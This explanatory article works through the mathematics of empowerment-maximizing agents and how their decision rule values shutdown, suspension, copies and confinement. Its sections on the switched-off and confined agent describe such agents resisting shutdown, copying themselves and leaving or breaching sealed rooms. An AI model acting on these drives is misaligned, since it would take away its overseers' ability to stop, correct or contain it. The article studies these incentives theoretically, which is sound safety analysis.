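# How empowerment-maximizing agents value shutdown, confinement and monitoring

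## What empowerment measures and how an agent maximizes it

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent could change what it will later sense. Researchers in artificial life introduced it in 2005 as a motive for machines that have no task. An agent that maximizes empowerment moves toward states with many distinguishable futures, so its ranking of states matters to people who may want to switch it off, confine it or monitor it. Developers do not build current AI agents this way. The empowerment maximizer is a theoretical model, useful because anyone can work out its preferences by hand in a small world. Such an agent "prefers" a state only in the sense that its decision rule gives that state a higher number.

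### What an agent without a task could prefer

Most designs for artificial agents start from a goal, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Without a goal, it is not obvious why an agent should prefer one state to another. People do have such preferences, though. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, and would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and stands in the middle of the goal, where either side is within reach.

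In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned this into a general rule, which they summarized as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They started from high rank in a group of chimpanzees, money in the bank, and mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves a player can make. These seemingly unrelated advantages all widen the range of things their owner can do next.

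Options in this sense have to make a difference that the agent can notice. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all lead to the same perceived result. An agent that can reliably bring about two results and tell them apart has two futures to choose from, and empowerment quantifies this kind of choice.

### From actions to bits

Empowerment is defined using information theory, the mathematics of communication. A channel gives the probabilities of what a receiver gets for each signal a sender might transmit. For empowerment, the sender is the agent's actuators, the receiver is the agent's sensor some time later, and the world between them determines the probabilities.

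Entropy, written H, is uncertainty measured in bits: eight equally likely sensor readings carry 3 bits of it. The mutual information between an action A and a later reading S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

the uncertainty about the reading minus what remains of it once the action is known. This quantity depends on how often the agent picks each action. An agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing, however capable its body. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can produce.

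The usual version is n-step empowerment. Let Aⁿ be a sequence of n actions starting from state x at time t, and let Sₜ₊ₙ be the sensor reading after the last of them. Then

Eₙ(x) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) = max Σ p(aⁿ) p(s | aⁿ) log₂ [ p(s | aⁿ) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all action sequences aⁿ and all readings s, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions p(aⁿ) on the sequences. The number n is the horizon. In this basic form the agent fixes the whole sequence before it starts (the open-loop case), and only the final reading counts.

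When every action sequence has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of end states that the agent can reach and tell apart, as Salge and colleagues show. Once the sequence is known, the reading is certain, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is just H(S). This entropy is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely. In the calculation, they can always be made equally likely by picking one sequence for each reachable reading and giving these sequences the same probability. With N reachable readings, empowerment is therefore log₂ N.

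Noise lowers empowerment because some of the variation in the readings no longer comes from the agent. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible readings. If both actions always work, its empowerment is 1 bit. If each action produces the wrong reading one time in ten, its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states. By that description, the noisy agent has about 1.4 effective successor states, compared with 2 for the reliable agent.

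The maximization matters most when actions differ in reliability. Suppose "left" always works, while "right" works half the time and otherwise gives the same reading as "left". Choosing each action half the time transmits 0.311 bits. Choosing "right" only 40% of the time transmits 0.322 bits, the capacity. For larger problems, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best distribution by adjusting it repeatedly.

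### The open grid

In the simplest full example, from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent stands on an endless square grid. Its five actions are stepping in each of the four directions and staying put. Its sensor reports its position.

After n actions the agent can be on any cell that lies at most n steps away, since it can use up spare moves by standing still. There is one cell at distance 0, four at distance 1, eight at distance 2, and 4k at distance k. Adding these up gives

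1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

| Horizon n | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

The table shows that the number of sequences grows much faster than the number of futures. Most of the 3,125 five-step sequences are different routes to the same cells, and the sensor gives the same reading whichever route the agent took. Choosing sequences uniformly at random does not reach the capacity. For n = 2, an agent that does this returns to its starting cell one time in five but reaches the cell two steps due north only one time in 25, which transmits 3.54 bits. To transmit the full 3.70 bits, it would have to end on each of the 13 cells equally often.

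Even in the same world, an agent's empowerment depends on what its sensor reports. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent can push. If the sensor reports only the agent's position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. If it also reports the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. If the final reading also included a log of the agent's actions, all 3,125 sequences would count as different futures. Every cell would then score 11.6 bits, and the score could no longer separate good positions from bad ones. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), which uses the same n-step measure, therefore specifies that the output contains no copy of the actions.

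The score also ignores how useful the options are. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct cases in which a helper that maximizes a person's empowerment picks an interface with huge influence over things irrelevant to any goal the person might have, instead of one that would let the person reach all of those goals. However, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees a minimum level of success at tasks revealed later, provided the tasks favour no state in advance. Even so, a state with two reliable outcomes can score higher than one with three less reliable outcomes when the second would serve the agent better on average, and the guarantee disappears with continuous states. Keeping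 options open is therefore a defensible rule of thumb for an agent that knows nothing about its future tasks, but it works poorly when some options matter far more than others.

### Scoring a state and acting on the score

The distribution over actions in the formula is only a device for scoring a state, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, and does not predict what an agent will do there. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest taking out the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that is left. Empowerment is a property of the shell and its surroundings, so it does not depend on how the controller chooses actions or whether there is a controller at all.

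Behaviour needs a second rule. The common choice is greedy maximization, which Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe as follows. The agent goes through the actions available now. For each one it works out the states that could come next, computes the empowerment of each of those states, and averages them by probability. Then it takes the action with the highest average:

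choose the action a that maximizes Σ p(x′ | x, a) Eₙ(x′),

where x′ stands for the possible next states. There are thus two maximizations. The one inside Eₙ runs over imagined action sequences and yields a score. The outer one runs over the actions the agent can actually take now, and it yields a move.

Every cell on the empty grid scores the same, so this agent has no basis for choosing between actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used a similar rule and had the agent pick at random among equally good actions. When the scores differ, the agent moves toward the higher-scoring cells and tends to stay there. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated a greedy agent with a five-step horizon in a world of four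 rooms. It shuttled between the middle of a room and the food source, where it went when its energy ran low, and so used rather few of the options it had.

A greedy agent stays where it is if every neighbouring state has lower empowerment, even when a much better state is a few steps further on. An agent could instead compute the empowerment of every state and plan a route to the best one, but Salge and Polani consider this infeasible in general. Other agents maximize the sum of empowerment over time, with later empowerment discounted.

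Papers use "maximizing empowerment" in different senses. Ji and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, the capacity defined above, from effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual behaviour transmits. In their example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, a policy that seeks potential empowerment walks to the top and stays there, while a set of policies with high effective empowerment runs down by many different routes. Much current machine learning work trains such sets of policies under the name of skill learning, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) states that these skills do not maximize potential empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "empowerment maximisation" for training that targets both kinds at once. Potential empowerment is the relevant quantity for shutdown and confinement, because valuing them means comparing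 states. Ji and colleagues knew of no one who had maximized it at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings.

### The cliff

Salge and Polani use an example to distinguish having an option from using it. An agent may prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff because it could jump from there, but it will not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back.

In a hypothetical example, the agent at the edge can reach 16 distinguishable end states within its horizon, including lying broken at the bottom. One step inland it can reach 8, and from the bottom only the state it is already in. These positions score 4, 3 and 0 bits. A greedy agent at the edge compares staying (4), stepping back (3) and jumping (0), and it stays. The broken state raises the edge's score because the agent could bring it about, even though being in that state scores 0.

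This changes when the ground is slippery. If the agent has a chance q of sliding off at each step, staying at the edge is worth (1 − q) × 4 bits on average, and stepping back to firm ground is better once q exceeds one quarter. The real threshold is lower because slipping also makes the results of the agent's actions less predictable, which lowers the edge's own score. Salge and Polani also write that noise pulls the agent slightly back from the cliff.

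The 2014 experiment by Salge and colleagues supports this example. They placed agents in a simulated world of earth blocks, 3 by 3 by 8, and estimated empowerment by trying 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the locations reached. One type of agent could dig but not climb. It usually stayed on the surface, because digging down would have trapped it. Its estimated empowerment still included the underground locations, because empowerment counts the locations an agent could reach, even those it will not choose.

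### Measuring a loss of options

Falling off the cliff is a loss of a particular kind, and comparing it with other losses takes three measures.

- **Bits lost** is the score before the change minus the score after it. In a deterministic world each lost bit halves the number of reachable end states.
- **Share of bits lost** is the same difference divided by the score before the change. It has no value for an agent that starts at zero.
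- **Reversibility** is whether the agent can get back, by its own actions, to a state with its former score.

The first two can disagree sharply, as these worked examples show.

| End states before | End states after | Bits lost | Share of bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 10 | 50% |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | 100% |

An agent that goes from about a million end states to about a thousand loses the most bits in the table but can still choose among those thousand, whereas an agent that goes from two to one loses only one bit and has no influence left.

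Neither number measures reversibility. An agent that walks into a dead end and one that falls down a shaft may lose the same number of bits, but the first can walk out again. The greedy rule accounts for this difference only partly. Suppose two doors lead to rooms that each offer 16 end states within the horizon, and one of the doors locks behind the agent. If the way back through the other door takes longer than the horizon, the two rooms score the same and the agent chooses between them at random. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only end states from which the agent could return to where it started. Under that variant, the broken state at the foot of the cliff would not add to the edge's score.

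A catastrophic option loss is a loss of all or nearly all of the agent's empowerment that the agent cannot reverse. Analysts use this term, but the empowerment score has no threshold at which a loss becomes a catastrophe, and under the greedy rule, losing the last bit counts the same as losing any other. Suppose an agent can reach 64 end states, which gives it 6 bits of empowerment. One action changes nothing. Another has a 90% chance of doubling the end states to 128, or 7 bits, and a 10% chance of permanently reducing empowerment to zero. The second action yields 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 bits on average, so the greedy agent takes it. It would accept the same gamble at any risk below one in seven.

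## The switched-off agent

Switching an agent off is the most direct way to produce the bad outcome in the gamble just described, a permanent score of zero. An empowerment maximizer's decision rule ranks the off state last, even though the agent has no task for a shutdown to interrupt and no built-in instinct for self-preservation.

### Why the off state scores zero

The argument follows from the definitions in four steps.

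1. When the agent is off, every action sequence leads to the same sensor reading.
2. A channel with only one output carries no information. The receiver can predict the reading before it arrives, so H(S) is zero, and the mutual information cannot exceed H(S).
3. This holds for every choice of action probabilities, so the channel capacity is zero too, and the score is 0 bits.
4. Mutual information is never negative, so no state can score lower.

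The first step assumes more than it needs to. A switched-off robot's readings may vary, for example because its clock keeps running or people walk past its camera. The argument still holds if the probabilities of those readings don't depend on what the agent does. If each reading s has the same probability q(s) after every action sequence, so that p(s | aⁿ) = q(s), then the overall probability p(s) is also q(s). The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1, so every term of the capacity formula is 0.

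A greedy agent will therefore not step into a permanent off state while any other action leads to a positive expected score. The loss it avoids is finite because it equals the agent's previous score, which is 5.93 bits on the open grid with a five-step horizon and 1 bit for an agent with only two outcomes to choose from. Since the score cannot fall below zero, the off state never scores higher than another state. By contrast, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) showed that reward-maximizing agents seek death, modelled as a state with zero reward, if their other rewards are negative.

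### From a predator to a power switch

The argument first appeared in a footnote. In their 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues scored the cells of a maze by 10-step empowerment and found that cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze tended to score high. They remarked that the two measures would no longer correspond if a predator entered the maze. The footnote models the predator by assuming that all actions have the same effect once it has eaten the agent, so "empowerment drops to zero". The zero therefore follows from the modeller's assumption about the world. The agent needs only a model in which its actions make no difference after it is eaten, not a concept of death.

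Later work turned this modelling device into a general claim. Jung and colleagues called failure in systems such as a balanced pole a "death", which zero empowerment naturally represents. In their 2013 introduction to the field, Salge and colleagues equated vanishing empowerment with the agent's death and wrote that maximizing empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion".

Guckelsberger and Salge applied the argument to a power switch in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016). They reasoned that a deactivated robot has zero empowerment, even with a full battery, because it can do nothing to regain control of the loop between its actions and its sensors. Empowerment therefore differs from energy, which a robot can still have when it is off. They concluded that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to hinder anyone from shutting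 it down.

An agent that assigns zero empowerment to being switched off will resist shutdown only if its model predicts the shutdown and some available action makes it less likely. A robot that is still on can also score zero, either because its motors work but its sensors are unplugged or because noise hides the effect of every action. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that empowerment does not distinguish a loss of coherence in the agent from one in the world.

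*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) states the link more cautiously. It defines a terminal state as one in which the agent's sensors, actuators and decision-making no longer function. Every action in a terminal state leads to the same state, and the paper calls this a sufficient condition for zero empowerment.

Research on reward-seeking agents uses a similar model of shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room offers a choice between two states. Calculated in bits, empowerment is 1 at either room's entrance, at any horizon, and 0 in the shutdown state. The argument in that literature is that only a very particular reward function would make an agent choose shutdown, because shutdown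 leads only back to itself. The paper also objects that Turner and colleagues, whose theory it examines, move from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources without extended argument. These are separate for an empowerment maximizer too. It ranks shutdown last because its empowerment there is zero, and it would seek resources only for the additional outcomes they let it reach.

### The lava experiment

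In the block-world study described above, Salge and colleagues also tested whether the prospect of zero empowerment is enough to make an agent avoid dying. They added lava blocks, which kill an agent next to them in any of six directions. A dead agent's move commands produce no movement. The researchers added no penalty for dying and did not change the controller.

As in the digging experiment, the controller scored each possible next state by sampling 15-step action sequences in an exact model of the world. A dead agent stays where it is, so it can reach only one location and its score is zero.

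In the first lava world, which measured 5 by 6 by 5 blocks, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. The agent usually picked up an earth block from one block away, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. It never touched the lava. The controller compared only the states one action ahead, so it did not plan the bridge. Picking up the block and placing it over the lava each raised the score.

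In the second world, 8 by 3 by 7 blocks, the lava started above ground level in the corner opposite the agent and spread every fifth turn. At first it made little difference to the agents' behavior, and they moved to the middle, dug holes and placed blocks. From about turn 10, the lava cut short more and more of the simulated sequences, the estimates fell, and the agents began to respond. Most often, an agent placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. The second most common response was to dig a hole, close it from below and excavate tunnels. Other agents held the lava back with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

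Salge and colleagues grant that a large negative reward for touching lava would also have made agents avoid it. Their experiment shows that such a reward is unnecessary when a dead agent's actions have no effect in the world model. However, the conditions were favourable: the agents had a perfect model, the lava followed fixed rules and did not react to them, and 15 steps gave enough warning. The agents responded late, which fits the theory, since distant lava removed very few of the locations they could reach.

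The score includes fatal outcomes, and counts them separately if the agent's sensor gives them different readings. Suppose, in an example based on the island, that the agent stands on a single block surrounded by lava and has nothing to build with. It can stay, or it can step off in any of four directions and die. Its sensor reports location, so these are five different outcomes, and the agent scores 2.32 bits even though four of them are fatal. If the sensor gave the same reading for every death, there would be two outcomes and the score would be 1 bit.

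### An off tile on the open grid

The difference between being off and being able to end up off is easiest to calculate on the open grid. In this example, the cell immediately east of the agent is an off tile. Once the agent steps on it, its actions have no effect and its sensor keeps reporting that cell.

| Horizon n | Outcomes with no tile | Outcomes beside the tile | Score with no tile | Score beside the tile | Score on the tile |
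|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 3.70 bits | 3.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 59 | 5.93 bits | 5.88 bits | 0 bits |

With a one-step horizon, the tile is one of the five places where the agent can end up, so it does not reduce empowerment. With two steps, the agent cannot reach the cell directly behind the tile, because the only route short enough runs across it. With five steps, the agent can walk around the tile and loses only the two farthest cells in that direction. An immovable box in the same place would remove one more cell, because the agent cannot enter the box itself. That would leave 58 cells, or 5.86 bits, which matches the lowest value that Klyubin and colleagues reported around such a box.

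Under the greedy rule with n = 1, staying put and stepping north, south or west all lead to 2.32 bits of empowerment, while stepping east onto the tile leads to 0. The agent chooses at random among the four better actions, so it never enters the tile but may spend several turns beside it. With n = 2, staying leads to 3.58 bits and stepping north, south or west leads to 3.70, so the agent moves away. Moving away gains 0.12 bits over staying, while stepping onto the tile would lose about thirty times that much.

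The aversion comes from this comparison of next states. The mere existence of an off switch lowers the score slightly or not at all, and can raise it. Suppose the agent has a sixth action that turns it off wherever it is and blanks its sensor. The blank reading is an additional outcome, so one-step empowerment rises from 2.32 to 2.58 bits and two-step empowerment from 3.70 to 3.81. The agent never presses the button, but because having it raises the score, the agent would not dismantle it unless doing so led to a higher score. All this assumes that only the agent can operate the switch. Salge and Polani's robot, in contrast, shuts down whenever a human comes close.

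### Suspension and restart

An agent that has been switched off cannot turn itself back on, and Guckelsberger and Salge point out that its recovery depends entirely on outside help. They add that turning off an ordinary robot usually does little harm, because it does not have to repair itself continuously as an organism does. If nobody turns it back on, it eventually decays beyond repair.

Whether a restart counts toward the agent's empowerment depends on the agent's model and its horizon. The channel runs through everything the model covers, including timers and people who press buttons. If an agent on the open grid is off for exactly three steps and then restarts in the same cell with its abilities intact, the first three actions of any n-action sequence have no effect and the remaining n − 3 work normally.

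| Horizon n | Score if awake | Score if off for three steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.70 bits | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 5.36 bits | 2.32 bits | 3.04 bits |
| 5 | 5.93 bits | 3.70 bits | 2.23 bits |
| 10 | 7.79 bits | 6.82 bits | 0.97 bits |

An agent with a two-step horizon gives this pause the same score as permanent destruction. With a five-step horizon, the suspended agent has 3.70 bits of empowerment, which is a counterexample to the claim that a robot's empowerment always drops to zero when it is off. The claim holds for the one-step formula that Guckelsberger and Salge use, provided the restart is more than one step away.

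An agent's empowerment is lower when its restart is uncertain. Suppose the agent restarts after three steps with probability r and otherwise stays off with a blank sensor. With a five-step horizon, its actions affect the sensor only in a fraction r of cases, so the capacity is r × 3.70 bits, or 1.85 bits when r is 0.5. The agent's ranking of a temporary shutdown therefore depends on the probability its model assigns to the operators restarting it.

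Such an agent can also accept a pause if it gains enough from it. Suppose that engineers use the three steps of the pause to make it faster. If it can then move up to two cells per step, it can reach 41 cells in the two remaining steps of a five-step horizon, or 5.36 bits. It has 5.93 bits if it stays awake, so it refuses the pause. If the upgrade allows three cells per step, it can reach 85 cells, or 6.41 bits, and it accepts.

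An agent can find an interruption attractive if it restarts in a better place, even without an upgrade. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 by 5 grid. When the taxi delivers its passenger, the episode ends and the simulation returns the taxi to the centre, with a new passenger waiting. With a passenger aboard, empowerment was higher at the destination and up to two steps away from it, and Jung and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the jump to the centre. Ending an episode is therefore another way for the taxi to move in this model. Christov-Moore and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of a terminal state, which allows no recovery through an external reset. They also treat terminality as relative to the agent, so a state can be terminal if nothing follows it in the agent's own model, even though outsiders may be able to restore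 the agent's parts. An agent whose model includes a dependable restart therefore does not face a terminal state in their sense.

### What the switch has to break

The zero-score argument holds only if turning the agent off breaks the channel between its actions and its sensors. A switch that only halts the decision-making program may not break it, because Klyubin and colleagues treat empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings, excluding the controller. If the motors and sensors still have power, the body could carry out any sequence of commands, and strictly by the definition its five-step score on the open grid remains 5.93 bits.

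Published models avoid this problem by how they define being off. In the lava world, a dead agent's commands have no effect. Salge and Polani describe a kill switch as something that stops all of a robot's actuators. Christov-Moore and colleagues count the agent's decision-making among the things that fail in a terminal state. A modeller who wants a paused program to score zero has to add a similar rule, for example that a paused agent's only available action is to do nothing. The score is then zero because a channel with only one input carries no information, just like a channel with only one output.

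Sensors that still record what an agent did before it was switched off do not raise the empowerment of the off state, because empowerment counts only the differences that actions from that state onward could make. Suppose the agent's last act is to turn a dial to one of eight positions, after which its motors lose power but its camera keeps working. The camera shows which position the agent chose, but that position was already fixed when the agent entered the off state.

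The working camera does matter one step before the power cut. The agent can still bring about eight distinguishable readings then, so it has 3 bits of empowerment over any horizon that extends into the off period. If the cut also blanked the camera, it would have none. Similarly, when an agent knows the date of its shutdown, its last actions contribute to its empowerment only if it can still register their effects when the horizon ends.

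### Copies and successors

Turning off one machine may not end the program that ran on it, because a copy may be running elsewhere or a successor may take over. Whether the score still falls to zero depends on whose actions and sensors define the channel. Guckelsberger and Salge note that the formula applies to any chosen boundary between agent and world, and they assume in their own argument that some boundary already exists.

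If the agent's boundary is a single body, the copy belongs to the environment. The copy may explore and build, but the switched-off original can do nothing that affects what it senses, so its empowerment is zero. Making a copy then helps the original only as any other useful object would, for instance if the copy will switch it back on within the horizon.

The result is different if the boundary includes every machine that runs the program. Suppose two copies stand on separate open grids, each with a five-step horizon, and the channel covers the actions and sensors of both. Together they can reach 61 × 61 = 3,721 combinations of positions, which is 11.86 bits. Turning one off halves the pair's empowerment to 5.93 bits, but this is not a catastrophic option loss, because the other copy keeps its full range of movement. If instead the second copy starts only when the first one stops, empowerment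 is 5.93 bits before and after, and the agent is indifferent to its replacement.

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that the boundary of an embodied agent's self can move, so that its model of itself may come to include other agents that are reliable and coordinate with it. A dependable copy would be an obvious candidate, more so than a successor with different habits. Their proposal is theoretical, and the capacity formula does not determine how reliable another agent must be to be included.

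A third option is to keep the two bodies separate and measure the influence of one on the other. Salge and Polani define transfer empowerment as the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors, and they apply it to a human and a robot. In the dial example, the original has 3 bits of transfer empowerment over a successor that will read the setting. An agent that maximized transfer empowerment would rank its last moments by how much they let it influence its successor. An agent that maximized only its own empowerment would ignore this influence. Once the original is off, its transfer empowerment is zero too.

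An agent that pursues a goal in the world has a reason to copy itself, because a copy with the same objective can carry on the work. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation in AI agents, lists copying among the ways an agent may act against its own removal, and cites a 2008 prediction by Omohundro about agents that have an objective. A copy preserves an empowerment maximizer's empowerment only if the agent's boundary already includes the copy, because empowerment refers to the agent's own sensors.

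## The confined agent

An empowerment maximizer scores confinement very differently from shutdown, which removes the effect of everything it does. Locking the agent in a room limits where it can go, but its actions still lead to different sensor readings, so its empowerment stays above zero. However long the horizon, empowerment in a sealed space cannot exceed log₂ of the number of states inside that the agent can tell apart.

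### A sealed room on the open grid

The grid agent from the earlier examples, with a ten-step horizon, can reach 221 cells in the open, which gives it a score of 7.79 bits. Suppose walls now enclose it in a room of 5 by 5 cells. No two cells in this room are more than eight steps apart, so the agent can end on any of the 25 from wherever it stands, and its score falls to 4.64 bits. The table compares this room with others, with the agent starting at the centre of each.

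| Situation | Reachable cells | Share of cells lost | Empowerment | Share of bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 221 | 0% | 7.79 bits | 0% |
| 11 by 11 room | 121 | 45% | 6.92 bits | 11% |
| 5 by 5 room | 25 | 89% | 4.64 bits | 40% |
| 3 by 3 room | 9 | 96% | 3.17 bits | 59% |
| Switched off | 1 | over 99% | 0 bits | 100% |

Confining the agent to the 5 by 5 room lowers its empowerment by 3.14 bits but leaves it well above the off state. The measure of power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the same order, with both of the paper's closed rooms above shutdown. Empowerment falls to 0, the same as in the off state, only when the cell is so tight that the agent cannot move or change anything else it senses, such as the direction it faces.

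With a ten-step horizon, every cell of the sealed 5 by 5 room scores the same, so the greedy rule gives the agent no reason to go anywhere in particular. This changes if the middle of the east wall has a gap one cell wide. From the centre, the agent can then reach 84 cells outside as well as the 25 inside, and its score rises to 6.77 bits, which recovers about two thirds of the drop caused by the walls. The score rises with each step toward and through the gap, to 7.09, then 7.38, then 7.67 bits just outside, so a greedy agent walks straight out. If the room were sealed but the agent could make the gap with a single action, it would do that first and then leave.

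### What the logarithm does

The room removes 89% of the cells but only 40% of the bits because each lost bit means the number of options has halved, however many there were. Losing the first 196 cells to the walls lowers the agent's empowerment by 3.14 bits, while losing 24 of the remaining 25 would lower it by another 4.64. A large loss of options therefore looks small in bits as long as a few dozen options remain.

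The logarithm makes the agent much less willing to risk shutdown to avoid confinement. Suppose one action leads into the sealed room for certain, and another keeps the agent in the open but carries a probability p of permanent shutdown. Under the greedy rule, the agent compares 4.64 with (1 − p) × 7.79, so it stays in the open if p is below 40% and enters the room if p is higher. An agent that counted reachable cells instead of taking the logarithm would accept a risk of up to 89%.

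The logarithm also turns multiplication into addition. Anything the agent can set independently of its position multiplies the number of distinguishable outcomes, and so adds a fixed number of bits to its empowerment. A small room with enough such things in it can therefore give the agent as much empowerment as a larger room without them.

### When the contents outweigh the walls

Klyubin and colleagues tested both a fixed box and a pushable one, which separates the effect of walls from that of contents. The table gives the five-step scores.

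| | Sensor reports the box | Sensor does not report the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box acts like a short piece of wall, and seeing it does not help because its position never changes. If the box can be pushed, two routes to the same cell may leave it in different places, and an agent that senses the box can tell those outcomes apart. Klyubin and colleagues call the pushable box "an extra reservoir for empowerment". At most, it adds 1.86 bits to a five-step agent's empowerment, which then equals that of a ten-step agent on the empty grid.

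By the same reasoning, the agent would prefer a furnished room to an empty field if the contents added enough outcomes. At ten steps the field offers 221 outcomes and the bare 5 by 5 room 25, so the contents have to multiply the room's outcomes by about nine. For example, the room might contain lamps that the agent can see and can switch from any cell, one lamp per step. Three lamps give 8 patterns and 8 × 25 = 200 outcomes, slightly too few. Four lamps give 16 patterns and 400 outcomes, or 8.64 bits, and the agent now prefers the sealed room. This preference depends on the field being empty. If the same four lamps also worked outside, the agent could reach 2,352 outcomes there, or 11.20 bits, and the room would again be worse, by 2.56 bits.

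*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* treats this attraction as a defect. According to the paper, an empowerment-driven agent may get stuck on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds at once, and changing the agent probably wouldn't fix this. A greedy agent, like the one at the cliff edge, would only need to stay where it could flip the switch.

Simulations support the point that open space has no value of its own. Salge and colleagues describe work by Capdepuy and others on agents whose only sensors measured how many other agents were in each direction, so empty space gave them nothing to sense. When these agents were evolved to maximize their own empowerment, they formed clusters, staying close enough to sense one another and far enough apart to keep moving.

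In larger experiments, too, an agent's behavior depends heavily on which variables the score covers. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, a simulated ant shared a closed arena with a ball. When the score covered all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position, the trained ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, away from the walls. When the score covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball. The same paper describes agents trained in a version of Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, and scored only on the contents of their inventory. Early in training, these agents learned to build a "house" of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. A wall lowers this kind of score only if it cuts the agent off from materials or tools, so the agent can shelter with little loss of score. The evidence for the houses comes from individual runs,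 and these agents maximize a discounted form of empowerment over reactive skills instead of the n-step score.

### Narrow passages

A physical robot has shown a related preference for open floor. Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) built a wheeled robot that followed a human co-worker around a room with obstacles. They trained a statistical model on 950 recorded data points to predict how wheel speeds would move the robot, then used it to calculate empowerment for positions across the room. Whenever a simulated path ran into an obstacle, the calculation left the robot where it had started, because a safety module would have stopped the real robot there. Many commands near an obstacle therefore had the same result, so open floor typically scored higher than corners and places close to obstacles. To make the robot follow the human, the researchers scaled the scores by distance to the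 human and set all scores within one metre to zero.

The robot then took a path around the obstacles to a position that was no closer to the human than the one straight behind, but had more room to move. Salge and Polani write that the robot avoided the narrow passage between itself and the human because the passage would have constrained its movement. This is a single demonstration of a robot with two motives, so we can't tell from it how large a detour the robot would make to preserve its own empowerment. A companion character in a computer game gives a cleaner comparison. According to Salge and Polani, it would not enter a narrow corridor when driven only by its own two-step empowerment, but it followed the player through the corridor once its designers added a term for its influence on what the player sensed.

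A long corridor can score lower than a sealed room, even though the corridor may lead to the whole grid. In a corridor one cell wide and longer than ten steps in both directions, the grid agent can reach 21 cells, or 4.39 bits, compared with 4.64 bits in the sealed room. The score depends only on how many outcomes the agent can reach within the horizon, not on whether the space is closed. By contrast, Ji and colleagues found that short, narrow openings between two halves of a grid had the highest empowerment when the discount factor was 0.95, because an agent standing in one can quickly reach either side.

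### Walls, missing tools and cut lines

Operators can confine an agent by building walls, taking away tools or cutting its connections. These methods change different parts of the channel from the agent's actions to its sensor readings.

A wall leaves the agent all its actions but gives some of them the same result, since pushing against it has the same outcome as standing still. Removing a tool takes actions out of the channel's input, or takes away what they could bring about. Both can reduce empowerment by the same amount at first. If an endless wall stands directly to the west of the grid agent, it can reach 121 cells in ten steps, or 6.92 bits. An agent that has lost the ability to step west can reach the same 121 cells. If the agent beside the wall moves one step east, it can reach 140 cells, and it recovers more with each further step, but the agent that cannot step west can still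 reach only 121 after moving. That agent also does worse in the sealed room, where it can reach 15 cells from the centre but only 5 once it has moved to the east wall, and it cannot go back.

A tool can matter more than the agent's position. Ji and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a key at the top of a hallway opened areas that were otherwise closed. The trained agent started at the bottom of the hallway, fetched the key and then went to the middle of the enlarged space. Taking the key away would stop such an agent from reaching any state that only the key opens, even though no wall had moved. Losing a tool that duplicates another does not reduce empowerment, provided that the agent can still reach the same readings in the same number of steps.

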